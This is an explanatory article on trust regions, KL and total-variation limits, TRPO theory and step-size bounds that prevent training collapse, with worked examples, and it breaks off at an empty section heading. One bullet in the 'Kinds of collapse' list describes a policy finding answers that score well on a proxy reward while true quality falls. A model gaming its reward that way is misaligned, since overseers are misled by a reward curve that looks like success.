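# Trust regions and step-size limits in robust machine learning: when bounded updates prevent collapse

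## What a bounded update is, and what counts as collapse

Training a machine learning model means changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over thousands of small updates. Each update has a direction and a length. The training method estimates the direction from a sample of data at the current weights, and the estimate becomes less reliable the further the weights move. Many methods therefore limit how far one update can go. Some use a small step size, the number that multiplies the update direction (also called the learning rate when the step is in a model's weights). Others keep the update inside a trust region, the set of models close enough to a known one that a local estimate of improvement is still reliable. More generally, a method can impose an admissibility condition, a test that an update must pass to be accepted, such as a limit on distance, step size or expected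 harm.

Bounding each update is meant to keep any single bad one from ruining the model. Collapse here means a large drop in performance during training from which the run does not recover by itself.

Bounded updates are older than machine learning. Kenneth Levenberg in 1944 and Donald Marquardt in 1963 published damped curve-fitting methods, which shortened a step whenever the local approximation looked unreliable. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions.

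### When a step is too long

The simplest case is gradient descent on f(x) = ½Lx², where L is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope at x is Lx. Each step subtracts the step size η times the slope, so the new position is x − ηLx = (1 − ηL)x. The minimum is at zero, so x is also the error, and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηL. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires a step size between 0 and 2/L.

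With L = 10, the step-size limit is 0.2. A step size of 0.15 multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step, so an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and after ten steps it is below 0.001. A step size of 0.25 multiplies the error by −1.5, so the same starting error becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and after ten steps it is about 58, even though every step points toward the minimum, as in the first run.

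In many dimensions, the direction of greatest curvature sets the limit on step size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09. At 0.11, just above the limit of 2/20, it diverges along the steep direction, though it still converges along the shallow one.

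The rule is less strict for neural networks, whose loss is not quadratic. Cohen and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a step size of 0.01, for which the rule allows a curvature of up to 200. The curvature rose during training until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth with growing amplitude, as the quadratic case predicts, and about 215 iterations later the loss spiked. But the run did not diverge. The curvature hovered around 200 and the loss kept falling, unevenly, for the rest of training. The same pattern appeared across architectures and tasks. A step size small enough never to reach the limit avoided the pattern but slowed training. In one comparison, it needed 3,700 iterations where a larger step size needed 1,000. For a real network, then, crossing 2/L is a warning sign, but it may cause only a temporary spike in the loss, which does not count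 as collapse.

### The classical trust-region loop

Choosing η below 2/L requires knowing L, which is rarely known in advance and changes as training goes on. Trust-region methods get round this by checking each step after the fact. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, set out the basic loop:

1. Around the current point, build a simple model of the function, usually a quadratic that matches its value and slope there.
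2. Find a step that lowers the simple model sufficiently without leaving a ball of a given radius.
3. Evaluate the true function at the new point, and divide the actual improvement by the improvement that the simple model predicted.
4. If the ratio is high enough, take the step. Otherwise stay put.
5. Set the radius for the next round.

*Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) gives specific constants for adjusting the radius. If the ratio of actual to predicted decrease is above 0.75 and the step reached the border, the radius doubles, up to a fixed maximum. If the step stopped short of the border, the radius was not limiting it, so the radius does not grow. If the ratio is below 0.25, the radius shrinks to a quarter of its size. For example, if the simple model predicts that the loss will fall by 2.0 and it falls by 0.3, the ratio is 0.15 and the radius shrinks. A separate threshold determines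 whether the step is accepted, and with a threshold of 0.1 this step would be.

If that threshold is zero, the method accepts any step that improves the function at all, and it may never converge. Rieussec and Bastin cite a one-dimensional counterexample, due to Yuan, in which such a method cycles for ever among three points, two of which are not flat spots of the function.

The exact rule for updating the radius matters less than how the simple model estimates curvature. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms*, tested a range of radius rules with four ways of estimating curvature. The choice of curvature estimate accounted for 96.5% of the variation in results and the radius rule for 1.6%. Their explanation is that the rule governs the length of the step, and therefore how much computation a run takes, while the simple model determines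 the step's direction and whether the run converges. These were ordinary optimization problems with exact function values, so the percentages do not carry over to noisy training, but the separate roles of the rule and the model do.

### Policies, advantage and the surrogate objective

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A robot controller is a policy over movements, and a language model is a policy over next tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text. The algorithm runs the policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected total reward.

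The algorithm decides which actions to encourage by estimating each action's advantage, which is how much more reward the policy gets on average by taking that action than it usually gets from the same situation. An advantage of +1 means one more unit of reward. The advantages in any situation average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

Schulman and colleagues start from an exact identity. The performance of a new policy equals that of the old one plus the old policy's advantages, summed over the situations the new policy encounters and the actions it takes there. Nobody has data from the new policy yet, so the usual solution is a surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's gain from data that an older policy produced. The surrogate keeps the old policy's mix of situations, as if changing the policy did not change how often each situation occurs.

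Within those situations, it corrects for the changed action probabilities with the importance ratio, which is the probability of a sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose actions A and B have advantages +1 and −1. The old policy picks each half the time, and the new policy would pick them 60% and 40% of the time, so the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The average of ratio times advantage over the old data is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2, which is the gain in that situation.

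At the old policy, the surrogate and the true performance have the same value and the same slope. A small enough step that raises one will therefore raise the other, but Schulman and colleagues note that this doesn't tell us how small the step must be. The surrogate ignores changes in the situations the policy encounters, and these changes build up quickly. Ruys, in *Measure Once, Optimize Twice*, a lecture at the University of Texas, gives the standard argument that if two policies choose differently with probability at most ε at each step, the chance that they have chosen differently at least once by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 63%.

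An exact correction would multiply the ratios of every step so far. A hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800, and a hundred ratios of 0.9 to less than 0.00003, so a few episodes would dominate the estimate. Most methods instead keep the surrogate, which is easier to compute, and hold the two policies close together.

### How a bad policy spoils its own data

A supervised learner that takes a bad step can undo the damage on a later pass, because its training data haven't changed. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the data, and Ruys points out that a policy that shifts too far may never visit some situations again.

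Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, isolated this danger in a simulated auction against a rival who bid 5. Bids below 5 lost and earned nothing, and winning bids earned less the higher they were, so the best bids were just above 5. The policies started with bids averaging 10 and learned to lower them. Three runs used an actor-critic method, in which a second network (the critic) estimates future reward, with a step size of 10⁻⁸. All three improved for a while, then fell to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. Runs at 10⁻⁷ fell much earlier.

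REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest policy gradient method, multiplies each update term by the reward that followed. Once the policy loses every auction in a batch, every term is zero, and so is the update. A single step, even one based on good information, can therefore move the policy to a point where it loses every auction and gets no information about how to recover.

Kumar and colleagues then capped the distance that the weights could move in one update. REINFORCE kept a high reward in all three runs at every setting they tried. The actor-critic did well in several settings, but some runs stayed at low reward or collapsed later. Near one actor-critic collapse, the critic's estimates were so wrong that they ranked losing bids above winning ones. The cap limits only how far the weights move, so it doesn't correct such errors. Three runs per setting in one toy auction are thin evidence for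 how often this happens.

Language models can lose their training signal in a similar way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a code-editing run in which each answer earned either full reward or none, and almost all answers failed. The algorithm computed each answer's advantage by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt, so when all of them failed, every advantage was zero. Within 30 steps, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The run bounded its updates with ratio clipping from the PPO algorithm, but this did not stop the decline.

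### Two distances between policies

Keeping two policies close requires a measure of how much they differ. Total variation (TV) is the probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into another. For distributions p and q, it is half the sum of |p − q| over all actions, and it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p. It has no upper limit and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

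Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Treat all other tokens as one alternative, which rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Then:

- TV = ½(0.19 + 0.19) = 0.19.
- KL from old to new = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.20) ≈ 0.18 nats.
- KL from new to old ≈ 0.43 nats.

Unlike TV, KL depends on the order of the two policies, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. TV is half the average of |importance ratio − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, so a single sampled ratio is a very noisy estimate of TV. Here the ratio is 0.81 for the common token and 20 for the alternative.

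Proofs tend to need TV, but KL is easier to handle in algorithms. Pinsker's inequality links the two by showing that TV² is at most half of KL. In the example, 0.036 is below 0.09. TV is the same in both directions, so the inequality holds for KL taken either way. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to swap one direction for the other without losing the guarantee. The largest KL an algorithm allows is usually written δ. A δ of 0.01 nats keeps TV below about 0.07 wherever the limit holds. A small TV, however, does not guarantee a small KL. If a new policy gives zero probability to an action the old one took once in a thousand times, it may be only 0.001 away in TV, but its KL from the old policy is infinite.

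### What the limit applies to

A cap on weights, like the one in the auction, is easy to enforce but is a poor guide to how much behavior changes. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a tutorial page on the algorithm, warns that small differences in weights can make very large differences in performance. Ruys shows why with a policy that draws its action from a bell curve. When the center of the curve moves by 1 and the spread is 3, the old and new curves mostly overlap, with a TV of 0.13 and a KL of 0.06 nats. With the same weight change and a spread of 0.3, they barely overlap, and TV is 0.90 and KL is 5.6 nats. A fixed step in the weights therefore changes behavior more as a policy grows more certain, which policies generally do during training.

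Limiting how much the output probabilities can change, measured by KL divergence or total variation, avoids this problem. This takes more computation, and in practice the limit covers only the situations in the sample.

Adversarial training limits changes to the inputs rather than to the weights. The model learns to classify inputs that an attacker has altered by up to a fixed amount, called the perturbation radius. The weights can still move as far as the step size takes them.

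### Where the distance starts

Any limit on distance also needs an anchor, the model that the method measures distance from. One choice is the previous policy or another recent one. Another is the rollout policy, which is the policy that produced the training data, as the sampling software ran it. The third is a reference model, a fixed earlier model that is usually the one reinforcement learning started from.

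An anchor that moves with training limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the original policy. Twenty permitted updates of 0.05 in total variation (TV) can add up to 1, at which point the policy has no outputs in common with the original. Only a fixed reference limits the total distance, and it limits harmful and useful movement alike.

The previous policy and the rollout policy, which gathered the data, are often the same. When they differ, researchers disagree about which one the limit should be measured from. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman argued in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2022) that the limit exists to control how fast the policy changes, so it can be measured from any recent policy, provided the importance ratio still uses the rollout policy. They tested this on 16 video games by delaying the use of data. When the limit was measured from a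 recent policy, performance barely suffered until the data were about eight rounds old, or over 500,000 game steps. Measuring it from the rollout policy slowed learning when the delay was short, but the extra stability helped when the data were very old.

Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Their limit kept training stable when it was measured from the rollout policy, but performance collapsed when they changed only the anchor, to the old policy's probabilities as recomputed by the training software.

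The two results are probably compatible. In the games, the policies differed because one was older. In the language model, they also differed because the sampling and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. A limit measured from the recomputed probabilities excludes this second difference, which is the one that grew in Qi and colleagues' runs.

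### Kinds of collapse

What a run loses differs from case to case, and so does the measurement that reveals it.

- Reward can fall and stay down, as in the auction. This is the easiest kind to notice, since every training run records it.
- The network can lose its ability to learn. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, describe how the data in reinforcement learning keep changing with the policy, and how networks trained on such shifting targets can stop being able to fit new ones. A collapse in performance follows, sometimes well after the damage.
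- In adversarial training, robust accuracy (accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within the perturbation radius) can vanish while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high. A developer who tracks only the ordinary figure will miss it.
- A language model can shift probability away from good answers until sampling no longer finds them. The objective it is training on may keep improving in the meantime.
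- The measured reward can rise while true quality falls. This happens when the reward is a stand-in for what people want, such as a second model's guess at their ratings, and the policy finds answers that score well and are bad. The reward curve then looks like a success, and it takes a separate check of quality to show otherwise.

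## Trust region policy optimization: the guarantee and the algorithm that was run

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at every update. Schulman and colleagues derived it from a theorem whose conditions ensure that no update lowers performance. They loosened those conditions to make the algorithm practical, and at the settings they used, the theorem no longer guarantees improvement. TRPO still learned to hop and walk in simulation, while a similar algorithm without the limit did not.

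### The performance difference identity

The theorem rests on the exact identity described earlier, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. In the identity, a policy's performance J is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

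Let V(s) be the total discounted reward to expect when the old policy acts from situation s onward. If an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, its advantage is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s). Now run the new policy and add up these advantages, each multiplied by γ^t. The value V(s′) that enters with a plus sign at one step enters with a minus sign at the next, so all the values cancel except the one at the start. What remains is the new policy's total reward minus V at the starting situation, and the average of V over starting situations is the old policy's performance. Hence:

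J(new) − J(old) = the expected sum of γ^t × (old policy's advantage at step t), with the new policy choosing the actions.

For example, take a two-step episode with no discounting or randomness, in which V is 5 at the start. The new policy earns 1 and reaches a situation where V is 6, so the advantage is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2. It then earns 7 and the episode ends, so the advantage is 7 − 6 = 1. The advantages add up to 3, which is the difference between the new policy's total reward of 8 and the old policy's 5.

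A new policy whose average advantage is zero or more in every situation therefore cannot be worse than the old one, however different the two are. A limit on the distance between them is useful because training rarely meets this condition. Schulman and colleagues note that estimation errors make it practically unavoidable that the average advantage will be negative in some situations.

### Conservative policy iteration

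Policy iteration estimates the value of every action, then switches everywhere to the action that looks best. With exact values, this greedy switch never lowers performance. Kakade and Langford note that if the estimated value function V is off by up to ε, performance can fall by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is nearly 200 times the error at a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, creates a new policy that follows the greedy one with probability α and the old one otherwise. The expected gain grows in proportion to α. The harm from meeting different situations grows with α², because the new policy must depart from the old one twice, once to reach an unfamiliar situation and again to act badly there. The gain is therefore larger than the harm when α is small enough.

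They also worked out how small α has to be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, with performance and advantages rescaled to match, and let a be the greedy policy's average advantage over the situations the old policy visits. Setting α = (1 − γ)a/(4R) raises performance by at least a²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the greedy one in one action out of 4,000. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

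Unlike the TRPO theorem, this analysis accounts for sampling error. The algorithm estimates *a* to within a third of a chosen tolerance ε, subtracts that margin before setting α, and stops when the estimate falls below 2ε/3. With high probability, every update improves the policy and the algorithm stops within 72R²/ε² updates. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 7,200 updates.

A training run that never gets worse can still end far from the best performance if it seldom visits the situations that the best policy would reach. Kakade and Langford therefore assume that training can restart from a wide spread of situations. Their guarantee covers average performance from that spread, so performance from the ordinary starting point can still fall.

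### A bound for any pair of policies

Neural networks do not lend themselves to mixing, since a mixture has to keep every earlier policy. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any two policies by letting α stand for the largest total variation (TV) between them in any situation. With ξ as the largest absolute advantage, the proof runs as follows:

1. Run both policies with the same random numbers. It is possible to arrange this so that, in the same situation, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α.
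2. In any one situation, the old policy's advantages average to zero, so the new policy's average comes only from the cases where the two disagree. Each disagreement changes the advantage by at most 2ξ, so the average is at most 2αξ in size.
3. Until their first disagreement, the two runs pass through the same situations. The chance that they have parted by step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. Once they have parted, the average advantages in their two situations can differ by at most 4αξ.
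4. Replacing the new policy's situations with the old policy's therefore causes an error of at most 4αξ(1 − (1 − α)^t) at step t. The discounted sum over all steps is 4ξγα² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))), which is at most 4ξγα² / (1 − γ)².

The result is a lower bound on the new policy's performance:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + surrogate gain − 4ξγα² / (1 − γ)²

Here the surrogate gain is a discounted sum over all steps. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the gain and the penalty are both zero, so the lower bound equals J(old). The policy with the highest lower bound therefore never performs worse than J(old), and repeating this choice gives a sequence of policies whose performance never falls.

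Published versions of the theorem differ in the constant. In the conference proceedings, Schulman and colleagues used 2 and the largest average advantage in any situation. Their corrected version uses 4 and the largest single advantage, ξ, as in the steps above. Qi and colleagues state the theorem with 2 and ξ, which makes the penalty half that of the corrected version.

### What the bound guarantees at practical settings

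TRPO's usual settings are γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01 nats. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 39,600α². Step 2 of the proof limits the surrogate gain to 2αξ per step, or 200α in total after discounting. Pinsker's inequality converts a KL limit into a limit on TV.

| Largest TV in any situation (α) | KL limit that ensures it | Largest possible surrogate gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.0000125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
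| 0.005 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.071 | 0.01 | 14 | 198 |

At TRPO's KL limit, the penalty can reach 198 but the gain cannot exceed about 14, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement for a policy that uses the whole allowance. A guarantee requires α below about 0.005, and so a KL limit about 200 times smaller. Even then, the guaranteed gain is at most about 0.25 per update.

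Changing the constant does not fix the guarantee, because the penalty is still larger than 14. Replacing 4 with 2 gives a penalty of 99, and the tighter expression in step 4, before the final rounding up, gives about 25. The threshold for α is about 0.01 in both cases.

These are worst cases, and results on real tasks are probably much better. Even without the theorem, a limit of 0.01 nats in every situation caps the damage from any one update. The new policy's average advantage is then never more than 0.14 from zero, so by the identity, performance can change by at most 14 in either direction.

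### The natural gradient

The theorem limits changes in behavior, but an ordinary gradient step gives the fastest improvement for a given distance moved in the weights. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) proposed measuring distance by the change in action probabilities instead. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the weights. If g is the ordinary gradient, the natural gradient is F⁻¹g, the direction of fastest improvement for a given KL divergence.

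When the center of the curve is the only weight in Ruys's bell-curve policy, F is 1 divided by the squared spread. A KL limit of 0.01 then allows the center to move by up to 0.42 when the spread is 3 and up to 0.042 when it is 0.3.

Kakade compared the ordinary and natural gradients on a problem with two situations, where staying in one gave a reward of 1 per step and staying in the other gave 2. The policy initially spent 80% of its time in the lower-reward situation. The ordinary gradient gives more weight to situations the policy visits often, so it mostly reinforced staying there. The share of time in the better situation fell from 20% to as little as one part in ten million before the policy found the best behavior. The natural gradient got there about ten million times faster. Both runs followed exact gradients in vanishingly small steps, so small steps alone do not ensure that a policy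 keeps visiting the situations it needs to learn from.

Kakade's second test was the game of Tetris. Greedy policy iteration was known to improve impressively and then lose much of its score, and Kakade reproduced this fall but could not explain it. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly, but its score did not fall. The ordinary gradient did very poorly on the full game, though it eventually caught up on a smaller board. Both gradient methods avoided the fall, which suggests, from this one game, that smaller policy changes prevented it and that the direction of the steps mainly affected speed.

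### TRPO as Schulman and colleagues ran it

With the theorem's penalty, steps would have been extremely small, and Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. They therefore maximized the surrogate under a fixed KL limit, δ. Limiting KL in every situation was also impractical, so they limited its average over the situations the old policy visits. Each update then has five steps:

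1. Run the current policy and use the rewards that follow each action to estimate its value. One version of TRPO uses ordinary episodes. The other, called vine, returns the simulator to selected situations and tries several actions from each. This gives less noisy estimates but needs a simulator that can be reset.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the surrogate.
3. Find the natural gradient direction s by solving Fs = g. For a policy with 33,500 weights, F would have more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of F with one vector at a time. Ten rounds were enough, and a tenth of the data sufficed for these products.
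4. Set the length of the step to √(2δ / sᵀFs) times s, the longest that the quadratic approximation of KL allows.
5. Check the result with a backtracking line search. If the surrogate has not improved or the measured average KL exceeds δ, shorten the step and check again.

The final line search matters because the approximations used to choose the update's direction and length can be wrong. Schulman and colleagues report that without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance", though they don't say how often. This is the most direct evidence in their work that checking each update prevents collapse.

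TRPO's line search is a weaker check than the one in the classical trust-region loop, which compares the predicted improvement with the actual one. The line search evaluates the surrogate on data already collected, without running the new policy before accepting it. The radius δ also stays the same, even if the last update lowered the reward.

### The original experiments

Schulman and colleagues trained policies with 364 to 8,206 weights to control three simulated robots: a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker. They also included the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. All TRPO runs used δ = 0.01. Training on the robots lasted 200 updates, each using 50,000 simulated steps for the swimmer and a million for the other two. The learning curves average five runs.

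The most informative comparison was with a natural gradient method that used a fixed penalty coefficient, which amounts to a fixed step size. It otherwise matched the episode-based version of TRPO. Schulman and colleagues tried step sizes a factor of three apart and kept the one with the best final performance. Natural gradient did well on the pole-balancing and swimming tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. Both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks.

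A likely reason is that, with a fixed coefficient, the change in behavior still varies with the size of the gradient. When the gradient doubles, the step doubles and its KL divergence roughly quadruples, so a coefficient that is safe for large gradients makes learning slow when gradients are small. TRPO rescales each step to keep the KL near the limit. On the harder robots, however, the fixed-coefficient method failed to learn a gait at all, so the comparison is better evidence that a KL limit helps choose step sizes than that it prevents collapse.

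Another variant enforced the KL limit in every situation, as the theorem requires. This was feasible only on the pole-balancing task, where the variant learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. Schulman and colleagues took this to suggest that limiting the average KL divergence has a similar effect, but the evidence is weak because the task was easy and the policy had only six weights.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also tests TRPO on seven Atari games, learning from raw images with 500 updates per game and the same settings throughout. The results were mixed compared with deep Q-learning, an earlier method. Both versions of TRPO scored 20.9 on Pong, against 20.0 for deep Q-learning, but they scored 10.8 and 34.2 on Breakout, against 168. Each version ran once per game, and no run omitted the limit, so the results show that TRPO works on varied tasks but not what the limit contributes.

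### Dropped assumptions and later theory

The theorem requires exact advantages and a limit on divergence in every state, but TRPO estimates the advantages and limits only the average divergence. An average of 0.01 nats allows a KL of 1 nat in one state out of a hundred if the policy stays the same in the other 99. If the new policy visits that state more often, the average over old data will understate the divergence in the states the new policy visits.

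*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) proved a version of the bound that uses average divergence. The key step shows that the change in how often the policy visits each situation, summed over all situations, is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV over the situations the old policy visits. The penalty becomes 2γm/(1 − γ)² times that average, where m is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any situation. The bound still depends on a worst case, because m is a maximum over all situations, including ones the data may not contain.

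Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used this result to bound the performance loss from one TRPO update. If the update satisfies the average KL limit exactly, performance falls by at most √(2δ)γm/(1 − γ)². At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1,400 × m. But the identity alone already limits the loss to m/(1 − γ), or 100 × m, for any new policy. The newer bound applies to the kind of limit that TRPO enforces, but it improves on the identity's bound only when δ is below about 0.00005, again some 200 times smaller than the value in use.

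Shorter steps do not remove errors in the advantages. Achiam extended the bound to estimated advantages, and an error of up to c in every situation adds 2c/(1 − γ) times the average TV to the penalty. With c = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and an average TV of 0.07, the added penalty is 1.4. If TV is limited everywhere, the penalty for changed situations shrinks with the square of the step. The penalty for advantage errors shrinks only in proportion to the step, as does the surrogate gain. Once the errors are as large as the largest estimated advantage, no step has a guaranteed gain, however short it is.

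More data reduce c if the errors are random noise, so the million steps per update in the robot experiments will have helped. More data do not correct a biased critic, however. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) addresses errors of this kind in the value-estimation step. It reports that modified versions of two standard algorithms kept their guaranteed lower bound on classical control tasks and matched or beat the unmodified versions.

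The theorem also takes the rewards as given. If they are a poor measure of quality, or if an attacker has corrupted the recorded episodes, the guarantee applies only to the flawed rewards.

With exact advantages, the limit may not be needed. Liu, Li and Wei (2024) proved in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* that if a policy can set the action probabilities in each situation separately, the natural gradient with exact values shrinks the gap to the best performance at least geometrically at any constant step size, however large. The update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average advantage under the new probabilities therefore cannot be negative in any situation, so by the performance difference identity the new policy cannot be worse. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks,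 because the same weights affect many situations and a change that helps in one can hurt in another.

An algorithm can also guarantee steady improvement without requiring successive policies to stay close. Sun and Ellis (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, replaced the trust region with a different constraint that preserves this guarantee. Their algorithm outperformed both TRPO and PPO in their tests.

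Work on language models, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still usually starts from the original bound. The bound does not carry over directly, because reinforcement learning on text usually has no discounting (γ = 1), which makes the penalty infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derived a separate bound that depends on the length of the answer.

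## Conditions an update must meet before it is accepted

TRPO's line search rejects an update that exceeds the KL limit or fails to improve the surrogate objective. Other methods check the update's step size, how far it moves the weights, or the new policy's likely harm or performance. For some of these tests, there are examples small enough to show exactly why a run collapsed.

### A formula for the largest safe step

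*A Closed-Form Upper Bound for Admissible Learning-Rate Steps in Belief-Space Dynamics* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a formula for the largest safe step when updating a belief. A belief here is a list p of probabilities, one for each class, and training changes these probabilities directly instead of through a network's weights. The limit is 2·min(p)²/max(p), which is 0.67 for three equally likely classes and 0.029 for the belief (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

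Li and Li take two nearby beliefs and apply one gradient step to each. The loss is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the belief matches a target distribution q. If the curvature of the loss is between μ and L, a step of size η multiplies the squared distance between the beliefs by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². When η is less than 2μ/L², this factor is below 1 and the beliefs move closer together. Li and Li state the result for KL divergence instead of squared distance. They approximate the curvature for class i as 1/pᵢ, so μ = 1/max(p) and L = 1/min(p), and the step-size limit becomes 2 min(p)²/max(p).

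Li and Li tested the formula on three classes, starting with a belief p that gave each class equal probability. The target q was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the first 200 updates, then (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Each update multiplied the probability of class i by exp(ηqᵢ/pᵢ) and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. With a step size η of 0.1, the belief followed both targets. With 2.0, it put nearly all its probability on the first class and never recovered. Li and Li conclude that the formula marks "the threshold between stable belief tracking and boundary collapse".

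This is inconsistent with their own numbers. They describe a step of 0.1 as below the limit throughout, but the limit is 0.029 at either target. The step works even though it is 3.5 times the limit.

Near the target, each probability pᵢ equals qᵢ(1 + uᵢ), where uᵢ is a small relative error. Then qᵢ/pᵢ is about 1 − uᵢ, and after rescaling the update turns uᵢ into about (1 − η)uᵢ. The error therefore shrinks for any step size η between 0 and 2, whatever the target. The upper end of that range is 70 times the formula's limit.

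A step that is stable near the target can still fail when it starts further away. Just after the switch, the third class has a probability of 0.1 and a target of 0.7, so the update multiplies that probability by exp(7η) before rescaling.

- With η = 0.5, the multiplier is 33. The belief moves to (0.17, 0.08, 0.75) and then settles on the target.
- With η = 1, the multiplier is about 1,100 and the belief moves to (0.007, 0.005, 0.988). The second class is now 40 times below its target, and the next update gives it almost all the probability.

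For this switch, then, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, far above the formula and well below 2.

The run at 2.0 would have failed even without the switch. From equal probabilities, the update rule gives (0.93, 0.05, 0.03), then (0.01, 0.79, 0.20). The third update, 197 updates before the target moves, puts all but about 10⁻⁴⁷ of the probability on the first class. Li and Li report a KL divergence just above 2.3 after the switch, which is what a belief stuck on the first class would have, since ln(1/0.1) = 2.30.

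The formula is strict because it multiplies 2/L, the limit for ordinary gradient descent, by μ/L. At the first target, 2/L is 0.2 and μ/L is 1/7. A gradient step on a convex function does not need the μ/L factor. The proof also concerns an update that subtracts the gradient, while the test used a multiplicative update. At best, the formula is a sufficient condition for the subtracting update, and it does not show where collapse begins.

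Obeying the limit would also take a lot of computation, because the steps would be so small. With C classes, the limit is at most 2/C, which is 0.00002 for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and it falls further as the model grows confident. Li and Li list the translation from beliefs to network weights and the effect of noisy gradients as open questions.

### A cap on movement near a reward cliff

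In the three-class test, the target is available at every update, but in the auction that Kumar and colleagues simulated, a single update can remove the learning signal. The best bids are just above the rival's bid of 5, so successful learning moves the policy toward the point where reward drops to zero.

If the bids follow a bell curve centered on 5.2 with a spread of 0.1, the smallest the policies allowed, about 98% of them win. If an update moves the center to 4.5, one bid in 3.5 million wins. Each update used 250 bids, so a winning bid would occur about once in 14,000 updates, but the runs lasted only 500 or 1,000 updates.

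A small step size did not prevent collapse, because the size of each update also depends on the size of the gradient. REINFORCE collapsed early in all three runs at a step size of 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁶, two runs collapsed and one stayed at low reward, and at 10⁻⁵, no run reached a useful reward.

The cap described earlier divided the step size by the length of the gradient, so each update moved the weights by about the same distance. Kumar and colleagues tried distances of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001. REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run, though the threshold for "high" was only an average of 5 out of a possible 25 over the last 100 updates. Of the nine actor-critic runs, six kept a high reward, one stayed low and two collapsed, both at the largest distance.

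Switching the network to a smoother output function also kept reward high, without any cap, at step sizes where the original network had failed. With the smoother function and larger caps, REINFORCE did well in nearly every run, but five of nine actor-critic runs improved substantially and then collapsed.

The critic's errors explain at least one of the collapses. Kumar and colleagues examined an uncapped run shortly before its reward vanished, at a point with two auctions left. The policy had already won one auction, which would pay 10 at the end of the episode. Losing the current auction would leave the total at 10, while winning it would cost about 5 and add another 10, for a total of about 15. But the critic valued the future payments at almost nothing, so it rated losing at 0 and winning at −5.

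A limit on KL divergence would have been stricter here than a cap on weights. At a spread of 0.1, a limit of 0.01 nats lets the center of the bids move by 0.014 per update, so the move from 5.2 to 4.5 would take about 50 updates, each using fresh data. That might allow REINFORCE to reverse the move before it was complete, but the limit would not correct the critic's ranking. Kumar and colleagues leave tests of TRPO and PPO to future work.

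### A limit on expected harm

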